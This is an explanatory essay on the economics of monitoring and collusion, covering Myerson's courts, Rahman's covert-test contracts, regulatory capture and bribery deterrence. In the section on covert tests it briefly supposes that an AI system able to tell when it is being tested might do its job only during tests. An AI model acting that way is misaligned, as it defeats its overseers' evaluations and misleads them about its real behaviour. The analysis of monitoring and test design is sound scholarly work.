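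The witnesses must also be people whose loss of trust would hurt the leader. Myerson gives this job to the council of high officials described earlier. If its members see the leader cheat a governor, they will trust him to honour less debt. If that amount falls below 25, he can no longer keep any governor both honest and loyal. The court needs no further guardian because the leader guards the officials and they guard him through the rewards he has promised them.

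*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) explains why a leader might set up such a court voluntarily. In the model, a leader needs captains to defeat rivals, and he can pay them only after winning. If the captains never talk to one another, he can cheat one without alarming the rest. They know this, so he can credibly recruit only a limited number. He would always be better off if he could commit to keeping more. Bringing the captains together in a court helps because they will notice when he mistreats one of them, and even a courtier's unexplained absence can warn the others.

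An example with invented numbers shows how much a court can make the leader pay his captains. Power brings him 100 a year, a challenger arrives once in five years on average, and future income again loses value at 5% a year. If he cheats his captains, they all desert him, and he keeps the whole 100 a year until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 400 today. If he pays them, he wins half his battles and so stays in power longer on average. He does at least as well by paying as by cheating if the captains cost him no more than 40 a year.

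If a challenger came only once in fifty years, he would pay no more than about 14. The court also works only if courtiers treat an injustice to one of them as a threat to all. Myerson thinks this may be why family, old school ties and personal loyalty have so often held ruling groups together, even when these bonds had nothing to do with the group's policies.

### Good service to the ruler and bad service to the public

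The governor's crises hurt the leader, so he wants her to govern well, but many kinds of bad government do him little harm. Myerson says the essential contract in his theory of the state is between a leader and his active supporters, and the general population is not a party to it. His 2021 paper shows how much this can matter.

In that model, an official in a remote town can spend the budget on public services, keep it, or contribute it to the ruler's political activities. The residents know how good the services are, and the ruler can find out from them for free. But he has no reason to dismiss an official who neglects the town but sends him enough money. In one equilibrium, the official spends nothing on services, pays the ruler a fixed contribution and stays in office indefinitely.

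Residents can punish the ruler only by ceasing to invest in the businesses that the ruler taxes. This threat is credible only if investment is barely profitable, so the ruler provides services only where taxes take nearly all the residents' profits. In Myerson's numerical example, local democracy compares as follows with the best that a ruler's appointee can do, in amounts per resident per year.

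| | Residents can dismiss the official | Only the ruler can |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on services | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| Share of residents who invest | 100% | 75% |
| Residents' average gain | 2.96 | 0 |
| Gain to the official and any ruler | 0.09 | 1.82 |

If a successful business returned 6 instead of 7, the ruler's appointee would provide no services. Local democracy can fail too, since residents who distrust every official will dismiss good ones, and officials who expect this will steal. But residents can at least reward good service when they see it.

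Some evidence supports the model. Myerson quotes a 1983 report on Botswana by Louise Fortmann, who found that officers could damage their careers by failing to meet a minister's plane but not by ignoring a village. "Villagers hire, evaluate, promote, and fire no one," she wrote. He also cites a study by Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, which found that village elections in rural China significantly increased spending on public goods.

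Career-long rewards can serve the public when voters control them. In *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023), the best way for voters to motivate politicians is to make their seats safer after good performance and less safe after bad. First-term politicians are among the most vulnerable and work hardest. Effort and vulnerability tend to decline with time in office, so voters can end up with an entrenched elite too. But its members gain their security by performing well for the voters.

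Myerson doubts that an autocrat would let residents dismiss officials, even if he kept the power to appoint new ones. The autocrat could sell each vacancy, so his supporters might suspect him of secretly encouraging the vote that removed them. Successful local leaders could also become rivals for national power, which gives elected national politicians a reason to resist local democracy as well. In Pakistan before 2013, military regimes established democratic local governments three times, and each time the local governments disappeared after national democracy returned.

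## Monitoring the monitor by secretly recommending violations

Rewarding officials for good service requires somebody to monitor how they behave. Monitoring takes effort, and often nobody else can tell whether the monitor made any. The economist David Rahman proposed a way to motivate monitors in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), which the American Economic Review published in 2012.

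In Rahman's opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the bills every night. She is too busy to check the till herself, so she has to rely on his report.

If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count. He can report that everything matches and go home. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, he will report one every night without counting, and if she pays for nights without a mismatch, he will never report one. Earlier economists recommended pay that does not depend on the report, because it leaves a monitor willing to tell the truth. But they assumed that checking took no effort, and their solution fails if it takes any.

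In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob therefore has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Suppose that counting takes Bob effort worth 1 and that Ann takes money one night in ten. If every right answer earns the same wage, Bob can report "no mismatch" without counting and be right nine times in ten. Counting raises his chance of being paid by only one in ten, so the wage must be at least 10 to make it worthwhile. Ann can get Bob to count for less by paying 10 for a correct "mismatch" and about 1.11 for a correct "no mismatch". Either guess then earns 1 on average, while counting earns 2, or 1 after subtracting the effort. Her average payment falls from 10 to 2.

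The deal works less well if a waiter also steals, because Bob loses his pay if he honestly reports a mismatch on a night when Ann took nothing. With equal wages, Bob should report a mismatch only if Ann is more likely than the waiter to have caused it. With the unequal payments, he should report it unless the waiter is more than nine times as likely as Ann to have caused it, though Ann would have to raise both payments somewhat to keep him counting. Rahman's full model avoids this problem by giving the waiter a reason not to steal.

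### Robinson and Friday

The full contract has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Friday gives up leisure worth 1 if he works, and Robinson gives up leisure worth 1 if he monitors. By monitoring, Robinson learns whether Friday worked. The owner sees only Robinson's report.

Ideally, Friday would always work and Robinson would hardly ever monitor, since monitoring produces nothing. But Robinson, like the toll inspector, would stop checking if he knew there was nothing to find, and Friday would then stop working.

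The owner therefore gives them separate, confidential instructions. He tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Independently, he tells Robinson to monitor with probability σ and to rest otherwise. Let μ be 0.9 and σ be 0.1. The owner pays only on days when he has told Robinson to monitor, and only if the report matches Friday's instruction:

- For a correct "worked", Robinson gets 1/μ, or about 1.11, and Friday gets 1/σ, or 10.
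- For a correct "shirked", Robinson gets 1/(1 − μ), or 10, and Friday gets nothing.

Robinson does not know Friday's instruction. When his own instruction is to monitor, his payoffs, including leisure, are as follows:

| Robinson's choice | If Friday's instruction is to work (90%) | If it is to shirk (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports truthfully | 1.11 | 10 | 2 |
| Rests and reports "worked" | 2.11 | 1 | 2 |
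| Rests and reports "shirked" | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Robinson is indifferent between doing his job and guessing. Monitoring and then lying is worse, since he would earn 1 on average by always giving the same report and nothing by always giving the wrong one. On his days off, he gets 1 by resting and nothing by monitoring, so he rests.

Friday is also indifferent when he is told to work. Working pays him 10 one time in ten, or 1 on average, while shirking gives him leisure worth 1 and no pay. When he is told to shirk, he gets 1 by shirking and nothing by working.

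The owner can make obedience strictly better by raising every payment by a tenth. Robinson then gets 2.2 if he monitors honestly and 2.1 if he rests, whichever report he gives after resting. Friday gets 1.1 if he works and 1 if he shirks.

Over 100 days, Friday works on about 90 and shirks under instruction on the other 10. Robinson monitors on about 10 of the 100 days, but Friday is shirking on only one of them. Friday's other nine days of shirking don't test Robinson, because he is resting. The owner can avoid this waste by telling Friday to shirk only on days when Robinson monitors, which reduces the planned shirking to one day in 100. When Friday is told to work, the probability that Robinson is monitoring is then one in eleven, so Friday's payment has to rise from 10 to 11.

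The owner acts as Myerson's trustworthy mediator, but he also makes pay depend on the confidential instructions. Strausz (2012), in *Mediated contracts and mechanism design*, shows that such contracts are equivalent to mechanisms Myerson described in 1982. Myerson's framework already allowed pay and instructions to be correlated, but later economists had not recognised how much this mattered.

### Which breaches payments can prevent

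The owner can get closer to his ideal by testing less often and raising his largest payment. If μ is 0.99 and σ is 0.01, Friday works on 99 days in 100 and Robinson monitors on one. The owner's average bill falls slightly, from 1.10 a day to 1.01, but his largest payment rises from 10 to 100. He can never reach the ideal, because Robinson's job would then be pointless. Rahman calls the ideal virtually enforceable because enforceable outcomes exist as close to it as one likes.

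To state the general results, let a plan π give the probability of each combination *a* of instructions. Let Pr(*s*|*a*) be the probability of the reports *s* when everyone obeys *a* and reports honestly, and let Pr(*s*|*a*, *d*) be the probability when one player follows a deviation *d* instead. A player can deviate by disobeying, misreporting or both. A deviation is detectable if the two probabilities differ for some *a* and some *s*.

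By Rahman's minimax lemma, a plan is exactly enforceable if and only if no player *i* has a deviation *d* that brings a gain before payments,

Δ*v*ᵢ(π, *d*) > 0,

and also leaves the reports unchanged,

Pr(*s*|*a*, *d*) = Pr(*s*|*a*) for every *s* and every *a* that π uses.

Payments depend on instructions and reports, so they cannot punish a deviation that never changes a report. The lemma adds that a single set of payments can deter all the others. To prove it, Rahman imagines a contest in which the principal, who sets the contract, chooses payments and an opponent chooses a deviation. The opponent receives what the deviation gains after payments. In such a contest, the order of moves does not affect the result. So if the principal could deter each deviation by choosing payments after seeing it, some single set of payments deters them all.

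An earlier draft, Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2009), compares this to hide-and-seek with the seeker moving second. If Robinson plans to rest and report "worked", telling Friday to shirk exposes him, and if he plans to rest and report "shirked", telling Friday to work does. Neither instruction exposes both plans, so Friday's instruction has to vary. The owner must also compare each report with that day's instruction, because a Robinson who rested and reported "worked" at random nine times in ten would produce the same overall figures as an honest one.

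The main theorem concerns virtual enforcement. A plan π is virtually enforceable for all possible preferences if and only if, for every deviation *d* that disobeys an instruction in π, there are some *a* and *s* with

Pr(*s*|*a*, *d*) ≠ Pr(*s*|*a*).

Here *a* can be a combination that π never uses. Friday's shirking doesn't change any report while Robinson rests, but it is still detectable because Robinson would notice it if he monitored.

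Requiring this for all preferences is demanding, and the owner's ideal does not quite meet it. A Robinson who loved monitoring could do it on his days off and then report at random. His reports would look the same as if he had rested, so no payment could stop him. The contract works because the Robinson in the example prefers resting to monitoring.

When the principal knows people's preferences, some undetectable deviations may be harmless because nobody wants to make them, but the exact condition is more complicated. In one version of the example, Friday can also play solitaire, which looks like work to Robinson. On days when Robinson monitors, solitaire gives Friday the same pay as work plus leisure worth 1. On other days, it is as good for him as work. Friday will therefore never work if there is any chance that Robinson is monitoring, and he will shirk if there is none. Rahman shows that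 a single limit on the size of payments must be enough to deter every profitable deviation, and that the people whose behavior exposes a deviation must be willing to behave that way.

If the other players have enough different actions, the basic requirement that all disobedience be detectable is met for almost every way in which reports could depend on actions. This holds even if only one person observes anything and can report only yes or no.

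### How the regress ends

The theorem requires disobedience of the plan to be detectable, but not departures from monitoring. The monitor might therefore depart from monitoring in a way nobody can detect. Rahman argues that such departures do no harm, and the example of Ann and Bob illustrates his argument.

1. Suppose that a waiter's thefts come to light if Bob counts the money by hand, and that Bob would rather do something else.
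2. If the alternative would ever lead to a different report, Ann can sometimes create the conditions in which it does and pay Bob accordingly. Guessing fails this way on nights when she has taken money.
3. If the alternative would never lead to a different report, whatever anyone else does, it reveals the waiter's thefts just as often as counting by hand. Weighing the coins on an accurate scale might be an example. Ann can let Bob weigh them.
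4. Bob may then prefer some third method to weighing. Either Ann can detect the switch and deter it, or the third method also reveals the thefts.
5. Each undetectable switch leaves Bob better off, so he never returns to a method he has given up. If he has a finite number of methods, he must eventually reach one that reveals theft and that he has no profitable, undetectable way to abandon.

Ann never needs a second monitor. Rahman's 2009 draft concludes that nobody needs to monitor the monitor. The later version concludes, more carefully, that the principal deals with the monitor's detectable deviations by having workers occasionally shirk, and that nobody needs to deal with the undetectable ones.

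A deviation is "undetectable" here only if it would not change the inspector's reports in any situation. An inspector who sleeps and writes "all correct" may produce the same reports as an honest inspector for years, but this deviation is detectable because the reports would differ on a night when money was missing. "Harmless" means only that the deviation does not weaken detection of the waiter's thefts. Bob might copy customers' card numbers while going through the bills. This would not change his reports about the till, so the argument does not rule it out, and Ann would need some other source of information about the cards.

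### Limits on payments

The nearer the owner gets to his ideal, the larger the payments he must be able to make. A Robinson who rests and always reports "worked" is wrong only when Friday's instruction is to shirk. If *R* is the reward for a correct "shirked", deterring him requires

(1 − μ)*R* ≥ 1.

An owner who can pay no more than 10 must therefore use at least one monitoring day in ten for planned shirking. In general, if every payment must lie between −*z* and *z*, a plan is enforceable if and only if every deviation satisfies

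Δ*v*ᵢ(π, *d*) ≤ *z* × Σₐ π(*a*) Σₛ |Pr(*s*|*a*, *d*) − Pr(*s*|*a*)|.

The sum on the right measures how much the deviation changes the reports on average. The gain from the deviation must not exceed *z* times this sum.

Rahman accepts that unlimited payments are unrealistic. He treats virtual enforcement as a benchmark for what a principal could approach as the limits on payment are relaxed. He also suggests interpreting the payments as future benefits in a long relationship, like the toll keeper's well-paid job.

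Planned violations also reduce output, because Friday produces nothing when he shirks. Rahman suggests replacing them with a harmless signal, such as having Friday change the colour of his socks. Robinson would then have an incentive to look at Friday's socks, but this helps only if he cannot see them without also seeing whether Friday is working.

### When Friday tells Robinson the secret

Friday can defeat the contract by revealing his own instruction to Robinson. If the owner has told Robinson to monitor and Friday to work, both can rest and Robinson can report "worked". They collect their full pay, and each gains leisure worth 1. The owner gets no work, but Robinson's reports always appear correct in the owner's records.

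Rahman offers several replies. Collusion is a problem for contracts in general, and people who cannot communicate cannot collude. It is also an equilibrium for Robinson to ignore what Friday tells him, though this is not very reassuring when both would gain if he listened. A better reply is to change the payments so that Friday has a reason to mislead Robinson. In one version, Friday also gets 10 if his instruction is to shirk and Robinson wrongly reports that he worked. Robinson can then no longer rely on what Friday tells him.

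Even so, Robinson could pay Friday for the truth, and Rahman admits that no contract for the two of them can prevent this. If there is another worker, Saturday, suitable payments can prevent collusion. The 2009 draft considers groups whose members share all their instructions and act together. The principal can stop them only if it can detect disobedience by groups as well as by individuals.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that collusion can badly damage the more obvious solution, in which each monitor is watched by another. In the model, a monitor can accuse a suspect of a crime, the next monitor can accuse the first of having no evidence, and so on. But a monitor who discovers a false accusation can also take a bribe to keep quiet. To prevent this, the reward for an honest report must be at least as large as the fine the guilty party would avoid,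 as with Basu's inspectors.

But a large reward tempts monitors to invent accusations. Deterring false accusations takes a larger fine, so the next monitor needs a still larger reward to refuse a bribe. If investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion.

Rahman's owner avoids this escalation because he already knows the right answer, so he does not need another investigator to judge Robinson's report. Strulovici calls the method ingenious but points out that the principal and the worker could collude to corrupt it. For instance, a worker caught breaking the rules could pay whoever keeps the secret instructions to say the breach was planned.

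### When everyone ignores the instructions

The contract also has an equilibrium in which Friday shirks and Robinson rests. If Friday shirks whatever his instruction, Robinson learns nothing about the instruction by watching him, so he may as well rest and guess what it was. Robinson's reports then don't depend on what Friday does, so Friday may as well shirk. Rahman acknowledges that equilibria of this kind always exist when a contract relies on messages.

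Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, found a way to rule them out in a related problem. In their model, a lead scientist assigns research questions to a team. A team member who makes the effort learns the answer to the assigned question, and closely related questions tend to have the same answer. The lead scientist knows the answer to only one question.

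In a simple example, two researchers each have a usual question, and effort costs 1. Each gets her usual question 98% of the time. Both secretly get the first researcher's question 1% of the time, and both get the second's the remaining 1%. A researcher who gets her colleague's usual question knows this is one of the rare occasions. The lead scientist pays her for matching the one answer he already knows, so she has reason to work whatever her colleague does.

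A researcher who receives her own usual question cannot tell whether her colleague has it too, but if so, the colleague is certain to be working. The lead scientist therefore promises her a little over 200 if both have the question and their answers match. The chance that both have it is about 1%, and in that case her effort raises the chance of a match from one half to certainty. Effort thus raises her expected payment by slightly more than the 1 it costs her.

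Both researchers work, and no other outcome is possible if they are rational and each knows the other is. The average payment is only about 2 each, but the lead scientist must be able to pay 200 occasionally. Ichihashi and colleagues mention that limited funds, dislike of risk or leaks about assignments could prevent this, and leave collusion for later work.

### The person who keeps the secrets

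Neither Robinson nor Friday could replace the owner. If Robinson owned the firm, he would have to pay Friday himself after the work was done, so he would not want to confirm that Friday had worked. If Friday owned it, he would have to set Robinson's test, and would gain by disobeying his own instruction to make Robinson's report look wrong.

The owner may also be tempted to lie about the instructions to save money. When Saturday is also on the staff, Rahman removes this temptation by having the employees pay one another. Robinson pays the workers whose work he correctly reports, and pays penalties if his report does not match their instructions. The payments always add up to zero, so the owner spends nothing and has no stake in the records. Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor the owner, but this covers only money paid under the contract. The owner could still sell the secret to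 Robinson, so others still have to trust him as the last guardian.

Rahman also describes a version without a mediator, in which Friday decides at random whether to work and later reports what he did. Friday then has to be exactly indifferent between working and shirking, so a small error in the payments could stop him from randomizing. Under the original contract, obeying the mediator can be strictly better for him than disobeying.

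The parties may also want to rewrite a contract after the worker has acted, and the threat of renegotiation usually causes harm. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2024) find that a mediator can completely offset this harm in a standard model of moral hazard. The only equilibrium outcome is then as good as if renegotiation were impossible. This still requires someone to run the mediated scheme as promised.

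### Covert tests in practice

Many organisations use something like Ann's deal. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by adding images of bombs to their screens or having someone try to smuggle weapons past them. Police send young people into bars to see whether bartenders ask for identification. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the ones workers check.

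The arithmetic is simpler than in Robinson's contract. Suppose that paying attention costs a screener *c* per bag, that a fraction *t* of bags contain a test, and that missing one costs the screener *V*. Paying attention is worthwhile if

*tV* ≥ *c*.

If one in every 1,000 bags is a test and the attention cost is 0.01 per bag, the penalty for missing a test must be at least 10. The supervisor must also discourage false alarms, because a screener who flagged every bag would never miss a test. The supervisor can detect this by opening the flagged bags. The condition on the penalty resembles the one for Hurwicz's ring of guards, but the penalty no longer depends on whether another guard is awake.

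Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, shows why it helps to know a test's correct result in advance. Sports authorities test an athlete's first blood sample and, if it is positive, a second. Once the second laboratory has used the last of the blood, nobody can contradict its report. If it does not care about the truth, it has no reason to run the test properly. Its report therefore can't be used to check the first laboratory, so the first has no reason to test properly either. The same reasoning applies to 1,000 samples if each test uses one up. If the authorities sometimes send a sample they prepared themselves, they can contradict a false report on it. This works provided that the laboratory can't distinguish the prepared sample from a real one and that the authorities are honest about what they put in it.

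Tests can fail if the people taking them learn to recognise them. A screener who can spot the false images can ignore every other bag and still get a perfect score. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested could similarly do its job only during tests.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a special investigations unit in 2005. Its investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border, obtained Medicare billing numbers without proper documents, and made false complaints about unfair labour practices to see how officials handled them. According to the titles of reports that Rahman cites, the tests exposed weaknesses in Medicare's screening of equipment suppliers and "significant vulnerabilities" in the Department of Transportation's drug testing. These results show that covert tests can find bad monitoring, but they don't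 show how much the tests improve monitoring.

The police have also used integrity tests on their own officers. In the "wallet drop", internal investigators left wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the cash. Investigators also left money in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers suspected of theft. These tests tempt the guardian to steal, whereas Ann creates a theft for the guardian to report, so an officer who passes every wallet test might still ignore a colleague's bribes.

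New York came closer to testing whether officers would report one another when it assigned honest officers to join corrupt groups. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman, whom Rahman quotes, thought their presence may have deterred corruption even though there were few informants, because nobody could be sure who would keep silent. His judgment is plausible, but it is not a measurement of the effect. Rahman uses such cases to show that contracts like Bob's are common, but gives no figures for how well they work.

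### Secret instructions in long relationships

The same methods can help people break the law. In *The Power of Communication* (Rahman 2014), competing firms use secret monitoring to keep prices high, in a setting where economists had argued that collusion was impossible. A trade association can pass messages between the firms.

In *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard*, Vong (2025) finds a different use for secret permission to shirk. In the model, a firm that cannot pay bonuses sends the same worker to a series of clients. Each client decides whether to accept the worker, who then decides whether to make an effort. Everyone sees the result, but a bad result may be bad luck. Without secret messages, the best the firm can do is have clients reject the worker for a while after some bad results. This motivates effort, but nobody gains anything while clients are rejecting the worker.

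The firm can do better by sometimes telling the worker privately that this job will not count. The worker shirks, and the result has no effect on later treatment. Unlike Friday's planned shirking, this does not test anyone. Clients know the firm does this, but not when, and they keep accepting as long as effort is likely enough. The chance of an easy day makes working there more valuable to the worker, so the firm needs fewer rejections to motivate effort on other days.

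Suppose a worker gets 2 when a client accepts, plus 1 for shirking. Effort produces a good result 80% of the time and shirking 40%. Clients gain 1 from a good result and lose 1 from a bad one, so they will accept if the chance of effort is at least one in four. By Vong's formulas, if the worker is patient enough, secret messages raise the worker's highest possible average payoff from 1.5 to about 2.6. But to give the worker that much, the firm must start by having the worker exert effort only one time in four, so early clients expect to gain nothing. Under the best plan, the worker and the average client both do better than without secret messages only if the future matters enough.

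The secret permissions do not last, because even a hardworking worker eventually has enough bad luck to lose the firm's favor. From then on, the firm could announce all its instructions publicly without changing anyone's behavior. Vong also assumes that the firm commits to the whole system of messages before the first client arrives.

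## Dividing oversight among several guardians

Rahman's contract fails if the worker and the monitor share their secrets. An older protection is to divide oversight among several bodies, so that an offender has to buy silence from all of them. Governments often do this to prevent capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, trace the American worry about capture to James Madison in 1788 and count the division of authority among branches of government as one safeguard.

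### How a supervisor comes to side with the supervised

The standard model of capture comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). It has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal can. In one example, a production engineer examines a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the two could not trade favours, the principal could pay the worker according to the reports and pay the engineer a fixed salary, which would leave him no reason to lie.

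Once the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer always reports that the sample is good, and the two share the worker's bonus. Paying the engineer for bad reports would not help, because the worker could then make bad pieces and share the engineer's reward. If the principal has no other evidence of quality, the engineer is useless.

The favours are rarely cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, and thought they did so to keep the workshop quiet. Defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they chose them for their talent. Such bargains are easier to keep in long relationships, so Tirole expects organisations to move supervisors around, hire outside consultants and rely on rigid rules that leave supervisors little to offer in exchange for favours.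 He adds that a special police unit to check the police only raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guardians again.

Agents can also pay a supervisor to stop monitoring, so that there is never any evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this kind of collusion.

Paying for honest reports works better when the supervisor looks for facts that the agent cannot change. Suppose a water company's costs are either 6 or 10 coins a unit, and a town that cannot tell which pays 10 for each of 25 units. A company with low costs then gains 4 × 25 = 100 as long as nobody proves what its costs are. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, writes the reward *s* that a regulator must receive for this proof as

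*s* ≥ *k* × Δθ × *q*,

where Δθ is the difference in unit costs, *q* is the amount the town buys from a company that claims high costs, and *k* is the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the regulator. If the company can pay only in favours worth 60 to the regulator for every 100 it spends, *k* is 0.6 and the reward must be at least 60.

The town can reduce the reward by buying less from companies that claim high costs. If it buys 20 units, a company gains only 80 from a false claim, and a reward of 48 is enough. But when costs really are high, the residents get less water.

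### Splitting what regulators know

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that honesty can become cheaper if the government splits tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A regulator who knows everything about the company knows what silence is worth to it, and can ask for all of that.
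2. A regulator who knows only part of the company's situation has to guess.
3. To be sure that the company will accept, this regulator can ask only for what the company would pay in the least favourable case.
4. The government therefore has to match only this smaller bribe.

Suppose that silence about its costs is worth 100 to a company with new pumps and 40 to a company with old ones. One regulator investigates costs and another inspects pumps. The cost regulator can safely ask for only 40 to stay silent, so a reward just above 40 is enough to make it report honestly. A single regulator who knew that the pumps were new would need 100.

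Step 3 is the weak point. A bolder regulator might ask for 100 and expect companies with old pumps to refuse. If the regulator can still report those companies and collect the reward, it loses nothing by asking, and only a reward of 100 will prevent it from doing so. Laffont and Martimort find that their result still holds under changes in the agent's preferences and in the order of events, provided regulators make offers that every type of agent accepts.

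Laffont's later model shows another advantage of dividing oversight. Two regulators look for the same proof that a company's costs are low, and each must decide whether to sell the company its silence before knowing what the other has found. If the other reports the proof, that silence is worthless to the company, which pays nothing for it.

Suppose that silence is again worth 100, that bribes lose none of their value, and that each regulator independently finds proof half the time when costs are low. A single agency using both teams of investigators would find proof 75% of the time and would have to be paid 100 each time, or 75 on average. With two regulators, one who finds proof knows there is a 50% chance that the other has it too, so selling silence brings in only 50 on average. A reward of 50 for each report is therefore enough, and the average total payment falls to 50.

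The saving depends on how often both find the proof. In the table, the chance that at least one finds it is always 75%.

| How the regulators find proof | Both find it | Only one finds it | Average reward, one agency | Average reward, two regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never at the same time | 0% | 75% | 75 | 75 |
| Independently | 25% | 50% | 75 | 50 |
| Always together | 75% | 0% | 75 | 0 |

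If both regulators always find the proof together, neither can sell its silence, because the other has the same proof. But the second regulator then adds no information, and the government pays its salary only to keep the first one honest.

With a flat reward of 50, both regulators may hide what they find, because silence becomes more valuable when each expects the other to stay silent. Laffont's remedy pays 100 to a regulator who reports alone and nothing when both report. This costs the same on average, but it gives two regulators who have both found proof a reason to collude. If one keeps quiet, the other collects 100 and they can share it, which brings the average cost back to 75.

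Laffont considers collusion the main weakness of all arguments for dividing oversight, because regulators who collude perfectly are no better than a single regulator. The government can make collusion harder by keeping each regulator unsure of what the others know. It should also avoid having them supervise each other, since they could then return favours directly. In joint work with Mathieu Meleu, Laffont finds that dividing oversight would generally be more valuable in poor countries, where bribery is easier, if regulators there had equally good means of investigation. But regulators in those countries are also more likely to collude, and the government can less easily afford a second agency.

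### Inspectors above and beside one another

A government with two corruptible inspectors can set one above the other or have both inspect the same people. *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement* compares the two arrangements. In its main numerical example, an offence is worth 15 to the offender, the fine is 16, and an inspector who reports the offender receives 8. A lone inspector would agree to a bribe of 12, halfway between the reward and the fine.

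Now suppose a second inspector, working separately, has a 75% chance of catching the same offender later and would also take a bribe of 12. Bribing the first inspector saves the offender the fine of 16 but leaves an expected second bribe of 9. The offender will therefore offer at most 7. This is less than the reward of 8, so the first inspector reports the offence, even though the reward is only half the fine and neither inspector has any scruples.

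Putting the second inspector above the first creates a chain of bribes like the one Basu and colleagues studied. The penalty for taking a bribe is 20, so the superior settles for a bribe of 10 from the first inspector. When the superior catches bribes 80% of the time, the first inspector expects to lose 8, which makes bribery and honesty equally attractive. Some bribery has to continue, because otherwise the superior would have no reason to check.

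Side-by-side inspection therefore produces more honest reports, but it does not necessarily prevent more offences. If an inspector's full effort costs 2, the formulas imply that people offend 40% of the time under side-by-side inspection and 25% under the hierarchy. Inspectors who work side by side duplicate each other's effort, and only the first to report an offender gets the reward, so offences must be more frequent to make inspecting worthwhile. Their total effort costs 3 instead of about 3.5, but this saving outweighs the extra offences only if each offence does little harm.

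The ranking can reverse when the state cannot punish inspectors severely. With a penalty of 8 for taking a bribe, a reward of 7.5 and full effort costing 4, the superior never checks and everyone offends. Under the same values, two inspectors working side by side still report honestly, and the share of people who offend falls to about 85%.

The model rules out agreements between the inspectors. If they could jointly promise silence, their promise would again be worth 16 to the offender, twice the reward.

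### Making colluders distrust one another

Offering leniency to the first person who confesses can weaken such agreements. Suppose two inspectors each take a bribe of 10 to hide an offence, and each would lose the bribe and pay a penalty of 30 if convicted. The first to confess returns the bribe and goes free. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. An inspector who trusts the other to stay quiet also stays quiet and keeps the 10, but one who thinks the other is more than 40% likely to confess does better by confessing. With a reward of 12 for the first confession, confessing is better whatever the other inspector does.

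In 2011 Basu proposed something similar for India's "harassment bribes", which people pay to get services they are entitled to. He would make it legal to pay such a bribe, double the fine for taking one, and make the official return the money. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo (2014), in *Legalizing Bribe Giving*, find that this can backfire if officials would rather not do the work, because they stop issuing licences as well as taking bribes. The proposal works better where law enforcers are independent and against bribes large enough to be worth reporting. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo would grant immunity only to people who report the bribe, as competition authorities do with members of cartels.

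People who bribe officials for something they should not have, such as a false safety certificate, may lose it if they report the bribe. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo would add a reward equal to what the certificate was worth to the briber, which may be much less than the harm the certificate does to others.

Governments can also keep offenders from knowing how large a bribe an inspector will accept. In *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang 2017), the government pays inspectors different wages and hides each wage from the people they inspect. Suppose an offence is worth 10 to the offender, a reported offender loses 20, and the government discovers one false report in four and dismisses the inspector. An inspector who earns 40 more than in another job loses 10 on average by lying and will not take a smaller bribe, so the offence is not worth committing.

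The government could instead pay this extra 40 to only half the inspectors. An offender who offers a bribe of 10 still gains nothing from the offence. Half the time, an offender who offers a token bribe meets an inspector who refuses it, so he loses 10 on average to the penalty. Nobody gains by offending, and the average extra wage falls from 40 to 20. The best spread of secret wages lowers it to about 12, according to Ortner and Chassang's formula.

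They compare this with Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor could no longer tell whether a small bribe would work. But secret wages can also make bribery easier. Inspectors already differ in how much they dislike lying, and in some populations cutting half the wages creates more opportunities for small bribes than raising the other half removes. The scheme also requires that inspectors cannot prove what they earn, for example by showing a payslip.

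Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, go further by giving secrets to both sides. In their example, a developer will make £10m from a hotel unless an auditor reports evidence that it would harm wildlife. A reward of £10.1m for the evidence would prevent any bribe, but they can halve the average payment with a game that resembles poker:

1. The regulator secretly gives the developer and the auditor a random number each, between 0 and 1.
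2. If the auditor hides the evidence, the hotel goes ahead and the two can share the £10m.
3. If the auditor reports the evidence, the regulator reveals both numbers. Anyone whose number is at least twice the other's receives £10.1m.

Somebody wins half the time, so the average payment is £5.05m. Suppose the developer offers to split the profit equally. An auditor with the highest possible number has an even chance of winning, which is worth £5.05m, and so refuses the £5m. Auditors with any number above about 0.99 refuse for the same reason. An auditor with 0.99 then realises that anyone still willing to make a deal has a lower number, so the chance of winning is again at least one half, and this auditor refuses too. The same reasoning applies down to the lowest numbers, so nobody makes a deal. The market for used cars is similar, in that buyers distrust any car that its owner is eager to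 sell.

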